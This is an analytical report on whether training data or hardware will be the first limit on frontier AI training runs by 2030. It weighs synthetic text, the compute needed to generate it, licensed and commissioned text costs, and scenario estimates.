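Rewriting existing text with a model multiplies what that text contributes to training, but each new version of a page adds less. The largest measured gain, 1.8 times, took more than ten generated tokens for every original token. Model-written textbooks depend less on individual pages, but the model that writes them learned from much the same web text.

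Of the text that models generate, checked solutions to problems come closest to an open-ended supply of training data. Epoch AI argues that developers could keep scaling up compute while human-provided data grows much more slowly, because they could use the compute to generate data for training models to reason. This is plausible in mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check large numbers of answers. Developers care a great deal about these skills, so the extra data would be more useful to them than most video. But no comparable checker exists for historical accounts or the quality of prose, and solved problems won't teach a model the many facts it would have learned from new web pages. The experiments with rewrites and textbooks also don't measure how much ordinary text checked solutions could replace.

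The small scale of these experiments is another reason for caution. Su and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models each used about 4.8e22 FLOP, roughly 200,000 times less than a run of 1e28 FLOP. Kim and colleagues' 200 million tokens are one 500,000th of the middle estimate of 100 trillion unique tokens. It is also unclear whether larger runs can use a higher share of synthetic text. Roberts and colleagues found that the best share rose with compute, but Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated high shares less well.

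### Cautious and optimistic multipliers

These multipliers apply to the effective tokens that remain after counting repetition. The last column starts from the middle estimate of 350 trillion, which assumes four passes over 100 trillion unique tokens:

| Estimate | Multiplier | Effective tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.2 | 420 trillion | Less than half the gain that Kim and colleagues measured for separate rewrites |
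| Optimistic | 2 | 700 trillion | Slightly more than their gain from inserted explanations, with some help from checked solutions |

The cautious figure is below the measured 1.48 because a 2030-scale run would probably make only a few passes over its text. Repeating text is still quite valuable at that point, so replacing the repeats with rewrites would gain much less than in an experiment with 16 passes. Kim and colleagues also used a generator much stronger than the model they were training.

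The optimistic multiplier assumes that the best small-scale method also works on datasets hundreds of thousands of times larger, without a stronger model to generate the text. The compute used by the largest compute-optimal run grows with the square of the number of effective tokens, so the cautious multiplier would make the data limit 1.4 times as high and the optimistic one would make it 4 times as high.

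## The compute cost of generating training text

Synthetic text might raise the number of effective tokens by a factor of 1.2 to 2, but a developer has to use compute to generate the text as well as to train on it. Generating the text can take anywhere from less than 1 per cent to more than 100 per cent of the training compute, depending mainly on the size of the model that generates it.

### The overhead formula

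Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter of the generator, and training on it takes 6 per active parameter of the new model. Generation compute as a share of training compute is therefore

overhead = 2Gs / 6Ne

G is the number of active parameters in the generator and N the number in the new model. The generator samples s tokens for every token the developer keeps, including rejected attempts and any reasoning that the developer later deletes. The new model makes e passes over the kept text. Four cases show how much the result varies:

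| Generator | Tokens sampled per token kept | Training passes | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the new model | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| As large as the new model | 4 | 1 | 133% |
| 100 times smaller | 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| As large as the new model | 4 | 4 | 33% |

These percentages apply only to the synthetic part of a training run. If generated text makes up 30 per cent of the processed tokens, the first case adds 10 per cent to the compute of the whole run and the second adds 40 per cent. Extra passes over the same text lower the overhead because the developer generates it only once, although the model learns less from later passes.

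For problems with checkable answers, s depends on how often the generator succeeds. If one attempt in 16 passes, s is 16, and a generator as large as the new model uses more than five times as much compute to produce an accepted solution as the new model uses to train on it once. The checker adds 4 bits of information to each accepted solution, or a quarter of a bit per attempt, compared with half a bit per attempt when half the attempts pass. Generating training data from very hard problems therefore takes a lot of compute.

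Rewriting takes additional compute because the generator must read the original page, and reading takes as much compute per token as writing. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a separate rewrite averaged 0.58 times the length of its source, so the generator read about 1.7 tokens for each one it wrote. Counting the tokens read raises the overhead in the first case from 33 to about 90 per cent. A developer can reduce this overhead by processing a page once and writing several versions from the stored result.

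### Epoch AI's doubling estimate

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that relying on synthetic data would roughly double the compute needed to train a model. In its example, a developer with a leading model wants to train a new one with ten times as much compute. If both models are compute-optimal, the new one has √10 (about 3.2) times as many parameters.

The smaller model has to write text good enough for the larger one to learn from. Epoch AI's earlier research had found that letting a model reason step by step, at ten times the usual cost per answer, improved its results about as much as training it with ten times more compute. The generator would therefore use ten times the normal compute for each token kept, at a cost of

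2 × (N/√10) × 10 ≈ 6.3N

Training on the token takes 6N FLOP, so generation and training take about the same compute. A larger jump would require more compute for generation. If the generator had k times less training compute and made up for it by reasoning k times longer, generation would take √k/3 times as much compute as training, or 3.3 times as much for a hundredfold jump. Epoch AI noted that extra reasoning usually stops helping after a 10- to 100-fold increase, so a developer could not make up for a much weaker generator this way.

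The estimate assumes that all the training text is synthetic and that the new model trains on it once. With four passes, the overhead would fall from 105 to 26 per cent. The estimate also assumes that the gain from reasoning, measured on the model's answers to tasks, carries over to the value of its text as training data. This last assumption is the most doubtful. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative because nobody had yet shown the technique working in pretraining a leading model.

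In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes rewrite web pages, then trained small new models on an equal mix of rewrites and originals. A new model with 6.2 billion parameters had an average benchmark score of 16.9 when the generator had 1 billion parameters, 17.1 when it had 12 billion and 16.7 when it had 27 billion. A small generator can therefore write useful text for a larger model without ten times as much reasoning, at least when the facts come from existing pages.

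Longer reasoning did not clearly improve results in these experiments. A prompt that asked a 1-billion-parameter generator to analyse the page and plan before rewriting it scored 13.7, compared with 15.3 for a simpler prompt that turned pages into mathematical word problems. The two prompts also produce different styles of text, so the comparison is only indirect evidence against Epoch AI's assumption. The assumption may still hold for new solutions in mathematics and code, where the generator has to work out something that isn't on the page.

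Epoch AI cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a precedent for using large amounts of compute to generate training data. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games as to train the model on them. However, the rules of Go determine exactly who won each game, and most kinds of text have no such check.

### What FLOP counts leave out

Generating text usually takes more chip time than training does for the same number of FLOP. During training, a chip processes many tokens of a passage at once. A model generating text produces a passage's tokens one at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory at each step. Generating many passages in parallel lets them share each read, but each passage needs its own memory, which limits how many a chip can handle at once.

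Niklaus and colleagues report enough detail to estimate the difference. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens. The model wrote about 9,200 tokens per second on each H100. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 3.1e13 operations per second, or 3 per cent of the chip's peak speed at 16-bit precision. The same calculation gives about 4 per cent for REWIRE, a dataset written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Including input tokens would raise both figures, but probably not to the 40 per cent assumed for training in the hardware limits. If generation runs at a tenth of the utilisation of training, an overhead of 33 per cent in FLOP becomes more than 300 per cent in chip time.

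Judge models require additional compute. A judge that reads every candidate uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a judge as large as the generator would double the compute for generation, although reading text uses chips more efficiently than generating it. Checking code also requires running it on ordinary processors, which FLOP counts don't include, and AI chips may sit idle while slow tests finish.

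### Published generation budgets

The published budgets are all for small models. The first four columns of this table come from Niklaus and colleagues, except for the chip-hours for SYNTH, where they give 4,000 and its developers' later accounts give 6,145:

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens written | H100-hours | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | 14,700 | 9,200 |
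| SYNTH | Fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 6,145 | 3,600 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Under 700 |
| REWIRE | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion | 352,000 | 320 |

REWIRE used 24 times as much chip time as FinePhrase and produced fewer tokens. Niklaus and colleagues found that generators with 12 or 27 billion parameters took 5 to 10 times as long as small ones and usually gave worse results. Much of this chip time therefore seems avoidable.

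To make SYNTH, researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities used a generator much larger than the model they trained on the text. They expanded about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers (*It's All Training*, 2026). Training a 600-million-parameter model on this text for about two passes took 843 H100-hours, and writing the text took seven times as long. For a 12-billion-parameter generator, the size they used to write the questions, the formula gives an overhead of 3.4, about half the measured ratio.

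The team trained four models on the same text, so generation time averages 1,536 hours per model, still nearly twice the training time. This figure excludes development runs and more than 81,000 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the examples used to train the generators.

Reusing the text can make generation a small part of the total even when the generator is as large as the new model. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 2.2 billion tokens of web text and used a generator of about the same size to rewrite it in three rounds:

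| Stage | H100-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the generator | 29 | 5% |
| Writing the text | 89 | 14% |
| Training the new model | 496 | 81% |

One round of writing took 29.8 hours, more than the 19.2 hours for one training pass over the original text. But overall, writing took less than a fifth as long as training, because the new model processed 57 billion tokens in total. The first row includes the judge models, which scored the generator's output for quality and faithfulness to the source while the generator was learning to rewrite.

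### How many tokens developers can generate

In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 140 billion tokens. The 100 H100s used to produce FinePhrase generated about 80 billion tokens a day, more than half as many, because the model they ran was so small. A token count is therefore a poor measure of generation capacity unless the model's size is also known.

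By 2026 even a fairly small developer could generate trillions of tokens for training. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models from Arcee AI, whose developers generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for training. In early 2024, all of OpenAI's models together would have needed about eight weeks to produce that many tokens. The largest Trinity model has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens. Generating 8 trillion tokens with a model of the same active size would take 16 per cent of the compute used to train the largest Trinity model, and a 3-billion-parameter generator would take 4 per cent.

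A 2030-scale run could use far more. Kim and colleagues' best method wrote about 11 tokens for each original one, which comes to 1,100 trillion for a dataset of 100 trillion. Here is how long that would take on 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the estimated size of Colossus 2 today:

| Generator | Tokens per day | Time for 1,100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, at FinePhrase's speed | 870 trillion | 1.3 days |
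| 70 billion parameters, at REWIRE's speed | 30 trillion | 5 weeks |
| 1 trillion active parameters, scaled from REWIRE | 2 trillion | 17 months |

The last row assumes that speed is inversely proportional to the number of active parameters. At the middle hardware limit of 24 million H100-equivalents, the same job would take about 24 days, a fifth of a four-month run.

Developers will probably need comparable capacity to serve their users anyway. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects running a model over its lifetime to take about as much compute as training it. Running a model takes a third as much compute per token as training it, so the model would process about three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For a training run of 1e29 FLOP with 20 training tokens per parameter, that is around 1,700 trillion tokens.

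Generating text is also easier to schedule than training. Each page is a separate job, so a developer can spread the work across distant data centres, use chips that are idle at night and start months before the training run. Generation uses chips that could otherwise serve users or run experiments, but it does not have to take any from the training run.

### How much of a data shortage becomes a hardware problem

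At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2e29 FLOP needs 816 trillion tokens. Four passes over 100 trillion unique tokens provide 350 trillion effective ones, leaving a shortage of 466 trillion. Synthetic text would add 70 trillion under the cautious multiplier and 350 trillion under the optimistic one, so a developer could use compute to fill 15 to 75 per cent of the gap. At 40 tokens per parameter, the range is 9 to 43 per cent.

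In the optimistic case, training on the generated text is likely to take more compute than generating it. The run would process 1,100 trillion generated tokens and 400 trillion tokens of original text to get the same benefit as 700 trillion fresh tokens. For a model of a given size, this takes 2.1 times as much training compute as the fresh tokens would. A generator 100 times smaller than the new model would add only 0.2 per cent to that compute, or about 2 per cent to chip time if it ran at a tenth of the training run's utilisation. A generator as large as the new model would add 24 per cent to the compute and, at the same low utilisation, could take more than twice as much chip time as the training run.

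Epoch AI's doubling is more plausible for text that requires hard reasoning, such as new solutions in mathematics and programming. It is probably too high an estimate of generation compute for rewritten web pages, because small generators rewrite them about as well as large ones.

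## Whether a data shortage stops growth or makes it more expensive

Developers can use compute to make up for missing text by repeating text, training larger models or generating new text. If no amount of compute can make up for the shortage, it sets a fixed limit on growth. The shortage makes growth more expensive if further improvement is possible but each step takes more compute or money than the last.

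### Measuring the extra cost

Let C∞(L) be the least training compute that reaches a loss of L with unlimited fresh text, and C(L, U) the least that reaches it with only U unique tokens. The compute penalty for the shortage is

penalty = C(L, U) / C∞(L)

A penalty of 1 means the shortage adds no compute to the run, and a penalty of 1.5 means the run takes 50 per cent more. If the shortage sets a fixed limit, the penalty is infinite, because no run on that text can reach the target loss.

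Here are the penalties for 100 trillion unique tokens, using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and counting two epochs as 200 trillion effective tokens and four as 350 trillion:

| Loss to match | One epoch | Two epochs | Four epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal run of 1e29 FLOP | 9.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Optimal run of 2e29 FLOP | About 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Optimal run of 2e30 FLOP | Impossible | Impossible | About 60 |

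The same supply of text can therefore either limit training outright or only moderately increase the compute needed, depending on the target and on how well repetition works. With four epochs, matching an optimal run of 2e29 FLOP takes 2.8e29 FLOP. Matching one of 2e30 FLOP takes about 1.2e32 FLOP, which the formula allows but which is far beyond any hardware expected by 2030.

The penalties for large targets are probably too low because they are calculated as if repeated data were equally useful to models of every size. The four-epoch run that matches 2e29 FLOP has about 115 trillion parameters, more than one per unique token, and a model that large relative to its data would be prone to overfitting.

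The penalty in money is the minimum cost of reaching a given loss with limited text, minus the minimum cost of reaching it if fresh text were free and unlimited. At the reported price of OpenAI's New Mexico site, 1e29 FLOP costs about $12 billion in hardware, assuming four years of use at 8-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation. A penalty of 1.2 at that scale adds roughly $2 billion. The model is also 41 per cent larger than the optimal one, so serving users costs about $5 billion more if serving takes as much compute as training.

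Fresh text would save this developer about $7 billion in total. The run needs 375 trillion more fresh tokens than it has, so they are worth an average of about $19 per million. A developer could pay more for text it planned to use in several runs, or for text that was much better than average.

### The cheapest methods first

A developer trying to minimise costs would probably turn to the available methods in this order:

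| Method | Cost, where known |
|---|---|
| Up to four epochs | 14% more compute than the same number of effective tokens of fresh text |
| Lower-quality text | No reliable general figure; twice the compute if each token is worth half a good one |
| A larger model | With four epochs, 19% more training compute at 1e29 FLOP and 41% more compute per token in use |
| Rewriting | About three generated tokens to replace one fresh token in the optimistic case, plus the compute to write them |
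| Licensed books | About $40,000 per million tokens |
| Commissioned text | $1,500 per million tokens at very low wages, $44,000 or more for experts |

Which of the first two methods is better depends on how bad the extra text is. A repeated token and a new one take the same compute, so a developer should use whichever lowers the loss more. In the saturation formula, the fifth pass over good text is 64 to 79 per cent as useful as new text of the same quality, depending on the estimate of R*. New text half as useful as good text becomes the better choice only at about the seventh to twelfth pass, again depending on R*.

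When data is short, training a larger model is a better first step than rewriting existing text, because a modest increase in size adds little to training compute. A developer with very many users might rewrite text first, since a larger model costs more to run each time someone uses it.

### What licensed text costs

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists two common kinds of licence. Some buyers pay per item, as Microsoft did when it offered HarperCollins $5,000 per book, split equally with the author. Others pay a flat fee for an archive or feed, as in Google's deal with Reddit for about $60 million a year.

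Google's 40 million scanned books hold about 5 trillion tokens, or 125,000 per book, so HarperCollins's price of $5,000 per book works out to $40,000 per million tokens. Licensing all 40 million at that price would cost $200 billion, slightly more than the hardware for a six-month run of 2e29 FLOP would cost at the New Mexico site's price. The books would add only 5 per cent to a stock of 100 trillion tokens. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over unauthorised copies comes to about $3,000 per book, or $24,000 per million tokens.

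Flat fees are easier to afford. Meta agreed in 2026 to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years and may train on its archives, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. But at $19 per million tokens, the archives would have to hold about 2.6 trillion useful tokens for even one year's fee to pay for itself in training. That is more than twice as many tokens as all the world's academic articles contain.

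Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* reports that the value of AI licensing deals for news companies now comes mainly from systems that read articles live to answer users' questions. The fees therefore overstate what developers pay for training text alone. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) adds that any single work in a huge training set is often worth almost nothing, which helps explain why buyers prefer whole collections.

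Under other licences, AI companies pay a share of revenue. Yahoo pays this way to use content from a collective of publishers in its AI search engine, according to Digiday's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. The article cites a Mather Economics estimate that publishers could receive 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue through collective licensing. That would be a large expense, but it would give developers no reason to train on less text, because the fee doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

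### What commissioned text costs

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of paying people to write the training data of 64 language models. They assumed that people would write 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, writing the data would typically have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. At 1.4 tokens per word, their assumptions give about $1,500 per million tokens, or $1.5 billion per trillion.

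The figure is deliberately low. The same method would put the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its 15th edition actually cost $32 million before printing.

Experts cost far more. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor, which recruits experts for AI laboratories, pays $111 an hour on average, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for lawyers. At $111 an hour and the same unrealistic writing speed, a million tokens would cost $44,000 before the recruiter's fee.

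Commissioned text is therefore not a realistic substitute for the web. Mercor pays its experts over $4 million a day in total. At this speed, that would buy about 90 million tokens a day, so a trillion would take 30 years. In practice, the experts write difficult problems and correct models' answers. A small amount of this material, used mostly after pretraining, can improve particular skills.

### Choosing a dataset when text has a price

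Kandpal and Raffel called for research on how to divide a budget between data and compute. *Practical Scaling Laws*, a May 2026 paper by Christopher Bryant and Hao Liu of the company Arena Physica, provides a formula for this:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^γ/U^δ

N, D and U again stand for parameters, processed tokens and unique tokens. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The three parts of h represent too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. The overfitting part doesn't depend on the length of training, because L is the lowest held-out loss at any point in the run.

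Bryant and Liu tested the formula on four sets of their own experiments, covering images, a physics simulation and children's stories, and on five published sets of language-model runs. In each set they held back about a tenth of the runs, either those with the most compute or those with the most unique data, and predicted their losses from the rest. The formula was more accurate than five earlier ones in 16 of 18 comparisons. For Muennighoff and colleagues' runs with the most compute, its typical error was about 6 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for Muennighoff and colleagues' own formula.

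One of the new formula's two failures was on small language models trained repeatedly on children's stories. Its error at high compute was about 18 per cent, against 8 per cent for Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. The new formula is therefore not clearly better for language models that make many passes over their text.

To find the cheapest plan, a developer adds the price of unique tokens to the price of compute and looks for the lowest loss that the budget allows. Bryant and Liu worked this out for a budget that would buy about 1e22 FLOP if data were free. They expressed the price of a unique token as the number of FLOP that the same money would buy:

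| Price of a unique token | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | Share of budget spent on data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 0% | 2.14 |
| 1e10 FLOP | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 12% | 2.14 |
| 1e12 FLOP | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 63% | 2.30 |

At the lower price, training a 4.4-billion-parameter model on a token once takes 2.6e10 FLOP, so a new token costs about 40 per cent as much as a repeat. The developer buys less text and repeats it a few times, with almost no effect on the loss. At the higher price, a new token costs as much as about 140 repeats on the smaller model, so the developer buys very little text and repeats it 80 times.

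The exact numbers mean little, because Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration. But comparing the price of a token with the cost of training on it is also useful for larger runs. Each training pass of a 35-trillion-parameter model costs about $25 per million tokens. Web text that costs far less than this has almost no effect on the plan, whereas buying books at $40,000 per million tokens costs the same as training on them 1,600 times.

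A developer that already owns text pays only for what it adds. Its existing tokens don't change the price of new ones, so it should buy more text only if a dollar spent on text would improve the model more than a dollar spent on compute.

### The case for a real ceiling

In every loss formula that accounts for limited data, a fixed set of tokens sets a minimum loss that more compute can't lower. In Bryant and Liu's formula, the overfitting term grows with the model, so loss starts to rise once the model passes a certain size. This minimum may be too low to matter by 2030. With one pass over 100 trillion tokens, no model can match an optimal run above 2.3e29 FLOP, but four passes at the middle multiplier raise that threshold to about 3e30 FLOP, which is above the high hardware limit. The higher threshold depends on how strong the evidence is that repeating data works for very large models.

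A more worrying possibility is that the methods for stretching text all reach diminishing returns together. Qin and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model paraphrase each document up to 16 times, and the number of effective tokens levelled off, as it had when text was repeated. Extrapolating from much smaller models, they concluded that paraphrasing would be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. That extrapolation looks too pessimistic, because Su and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model did improve when rewrites replaced some repeated pages. But the levelling off itself is well supported, and it makes each further gain more expensive.

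Rare knowledge is the best example of a fixed limit. If only one document records a fact and the developer doesn't have that document, repeating or rewriting other documents won't reliably recover the fact, however many times it's done. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that synthetic data cannot fully replace real data for unusual cases and new fields, though they don't measure how far it falls short.

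Developers can partly get around this by letting a model look facts up, for example through live access licensed from publishers, or by paying experts to cover specific gaps. Neither method helps if the knowledge is private or nobody has written it down, and looking up a fact doesn't replace learning a skill from thousands of examples. Rare facts barely affect average loss, so the penalties calculated from it leave out much of this harm.

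### How far power and chips can expand

Hardware is also partly flexible. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could greatly expand its electricity supply within three to five years. It expected power to cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips by 2030, so doubling the cost of power would raise the combined cost of chips and power by only 29 per cent.

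Spending more cannot remove every delay. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, but transmission lines typically take about ten, and the average wait to connect a new plant to the US grid had reached five years. A developer that decides at the end of 2026 to build more has three to four years before a run in 2030. The power supply is therefore nearly fixed for next year's run, but developers have more scope to get extra power for a 2030 run by paying a higher price.

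Chip production responds more slowly to large increases in demand. New packaging plants need complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff. Epoch AI expected production of the advanced silicon wafers used in AI chips to grow by only 5 to 20 per cent a year, much more slowly than production of the chips. AI chips used only a small share of these wafers in 2024, so AI companies could get more by outbidding phone makers. If they took all the advanced capacity of TSMC, the main manufacturer, one run could reach 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP, but a larger run would require new factories.

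### What "binds first" can mean

When developers can pay for more data and more hardware, saying that one of them "binds first" can mean several things. One meaning is that it is the first to fall short of the compute-optimal amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, 350 trillion effective tokens are enough for a training run of about 4e28 FLOP. That is well below the middle hardware limit of 2e29, so data binds first by this definition.

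An input can also be called the limit if it is the first to make further progress impossible. By that standard, hardware is the limit in the same example, because developers would run out of power and chips long before they reached the lowest loss possible with four epochs of the data.

In the cheapest training plan, the last dollar spent on text, model size or longer training lowers the loss by the same amount, so no single input is the constraint. But developers can't buy unlimited text or hardware, so extra text may still be worth more than extra hardware, or the reverse. With 100 trillion unique tokens, 2e29 FLOP and an R* of about 8, doubling the compute would lower the loss about three and a half times as much as doubling the text. If repeated text were worthless, doubling the text would help about two and a half times as much as doubling the compute.

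## Which limit comes first under different assumptions

Data is the first input to fall short of the compute-optimal amount whenever the data limit is below the hardware limit. With D effective tokens and r tokens per parameter, the data limit is

C = 6D²/r

Doubling the effective tokens quadruples the data limit, and doubling the ratio of tokens to parameters halves it. Increasing unique tokens from 30 trillion to 300 trillion therefore raises the limit a hundredfold, while reducing the ratio from 240 to 20 raises it only twelvefold.

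The formula understates the compute for a run that repeats its text, by 14 per cent with four passes. In Qin and colleagues' scaling law, training shifts gradually from being limited by compute to being limited by data, so the data limit has no sharp boundary.

### Eight scenarios

Under the middle estimates for each source of data, a developer has 100 trillion unique tokens of text and the equivalent of another 10 trillion from speech, images and video. Four passes over this data multiply the total by 3.5, and cautious use of rewriting multiplies it by another 1.2, giving 462 trillion effective tokens.

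For the supply of 462 trillion tokens, the right ratio is 20 tokens per parameter for a dense model and perhaps 120 for a very sparse one. Nesov gets 240 by multiplying Llama 3's ratio of 40 by six, but the 40 may already reflect lower-quality text. This supply comes from text that has already passed a quality filter, so multiplying 20 by six is more consistent.

The table shows when text would run short if the largest run grew at a steady rate from 1e27 FLOP in September 2026 to the hardware limit at the end of 2030. Compute would have to grow about 2-fold a year to reach the low limit of 2e28 FLOP, 3.4-fold to reach the middle limit of 2e29 and 5.9-fold to reach the high limit of 2e30. "Data" means that text runs short in the year shown. "Hardware" means that the run reaches the hardware limit at the end of 2030 with enough text.

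| Scenario | Effective tokens | Tokens per parameter | Data limit | Low hardware limit | Middle hardware limit | High hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate of text, two passes, dense model | 60 trillion | 20 | 1.1e27 FLOP | Data, 2026 | Data, 2026 | Data, 2026 |
| Middle estimate of text, four passes, highest ratio | 350 trillion | 240 | 3.1e27 FLOP | Data, 2028 | Data, 2027 | Data, 2027 |
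| Middle estimate of all data, sparse model | 462 trillion | 120 | 1.1e28 FLOP | Data, 2030 | Data, 2028 | Data, 2028 |
| Middle estimate of all data, dense model | 462 trillion | 20 | 6.4e28 FLOP | Hardware | Data, 2030 | Data, 2029 |
| A fifth of the indexed web, five passes at full value | 500 trillion | 20 | 7.5e28 FLOP | Hardware | Data, 2030 | Data, 2029 |
| The whole indexed web, four passes, highest ratio | 1,750 trillion | 240 | 7.7e28 FLOP | Hardware | Data, 2030 | Data, 2029 |
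| 500 trillion from text plus 400 trillion from images and video | 900 trillion | 20 | 2.4e29 FLOP | Hardware | Hardware | Data, 2029 |
| High estimate of text, ten passes, dense model | 2,400 trillion | 20 | 1.7e30 FLOP | Hardware | Hardware | Data, 2030 |

At the high hardware limit, there is too little text in every scenario. At the middle limit, hardware comes first only if a dense model has more than 816 trillion effective tokens to train on. That would require either a large contribution from images and video or an unusually large supply of text. At the low limit, which constraint comes first under the middle estimate depends on whether the model is sparse.

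The scenarios are not equally likely. The first would mean that the largest runs of 2026 already need all the available text. The sixth uses every page on the indexed web, including spam, and a very sparse model still runs short of text at the middle limit. The dates could easily be off by a year because the starting figure of 1e27 FLOP is a rough estimate.

### Why Epoch AI put power first

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated four constraints separately and gave an 80 per cent confidence interval for each. The midpoints in this table are on a logarithmic scale:

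| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP | 2e29 |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP | 7e29 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP | 3.5e30 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP | 1.7e31 |

Latency limits how much training can be done in a fixed time, because a run processes its batches one after another and each batch has to pass through every layer of the model and back. Chips have to exchange results at each layer, which takes a minimum amount of time however many chips there are. Larger models have more layers and train on more text, so beyond some size, no number of chips could finish the run within nine months. Larger batches would help, but only up to a point. The latency limit is above even the high hardware limit, so it is unlikely to matter by 2030.

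Epoch AI concluded that power would likely be the first constraint, followed by chips, and that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Fourfold annual growth from 2024 would produce a run of about that size.

The ranges come from a simulation. For each uncertain input, such as the growth of chip production, Epoch AI chose a low, a middle and a high value and fitted a probability distribution to them. The simulation drew random values from these distributions and calculated the largest possible run for each draw. Some inputs were correlated. For example, draws with a lot of text on the internet tended to have a lot of images, and draws with fast growth in power tended to have fast growth in chips.

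To estimate the data limit, the simulation combined text, images and video, adjusted them for quality and repetition, and projected the total to 2030. It excluded synthetic data. Epoch AI gave the result as 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens in one passage and 450 trillion to 23,000 trillion in another. The second range yields the published range of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter.

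The top of the range requires several generous assumptions at once. Epoch AI's illustration starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion from images and video. If this stock doubles by 2030, a fifth of it passes quality filtering, and the model trains on that fifth ten times, the total is 24,000 trillion effective tokens. This counts each repeat as much as the first pass, and two thirds of the total comes from images and video. Without the visual data, the total would be 8,000 trillion, enough for a training run of about 2e31 FLOP.

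If only text is counted, Epoch AI's central estimates make data the limit before power. Its 500 trillion tokens of text allow a run of only 7.5e28 FLOP, well below the 2e29 FLOP it considers likely to be feasible, and it expected fourfold annual growth in training compute to exhaust the text in about five years, around 2029. Adding 400 trillion tokens from images and video raises the data limit to 2.4e29 FLOP. Power is therefore the first limit in its central estimates only if an image token is about as useful as a text token, which later experiments on language ability do not support.

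The fixed ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter matters just as much. Epoch AI acknowledged in a note that sparse models could exhaust the data at a tenth of the compute or less, but it ignored this because researchers understood sparse models poorly. At 240 tokens per parameter, its estimate of the data limit would fall to about 5e27 to 2e31 FLOP. The midpoint would be 3e29, close to the power limit of 2e29, even with all the images and video included. Epoch AI also set aside over-training, which would use up text sooner, and training larger models on less text, which would let growth continue at lower efficiency.

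### How text can run out while data does not

*AI in 2030* says that developers could plausibly exhaust public human-written text before 2027, but that they are unlikely to run out of data overall by 2030. The two claims are compatible because public human-written text is only part of the total data supply.

If datasets keep growing at their past rate, public text will run out before 2027 only with a stock near the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI found that training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. In 2025 the largest disclosed dataset that Nesov cited had 40 trillion tokens, for Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. At 2.7-fold a year, datasets would pass 100 trillion tokens in 2026, 300 trillion in 2027 and 1,000 trillion in 2028. The date also depends on how heavily developers over-train their models. Villalobos and colleagues found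 that, depending on the degree of over-training, developers would use up the paper's estimated stock anywhere between 2025 and 2030.

The second claim adds images, video and synthetic text. Epoch AI suggested that multimodal data might increase the stock tenfold or more. Its trend leads to a run of 1e29 FLOP by 2030, which would need 577 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 2,000 trillion at 240. If the stock grew tenfold from 300 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, it would cover either amount, provided all the tokens were as useful as text. But Epoch AI's conclusion depends on either multimodal or synthetic data proving practical and worthwhile, and it noted that models would have to gain valuable abilities from the multimodal data.

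Its figures for synthetic text give less support. It estimates that OpenAI was producing about 36 trillion tokens a year in early 2024, a small share of the 2,000 trillion that a sparse model might need, though output has probably grown a great deal since.

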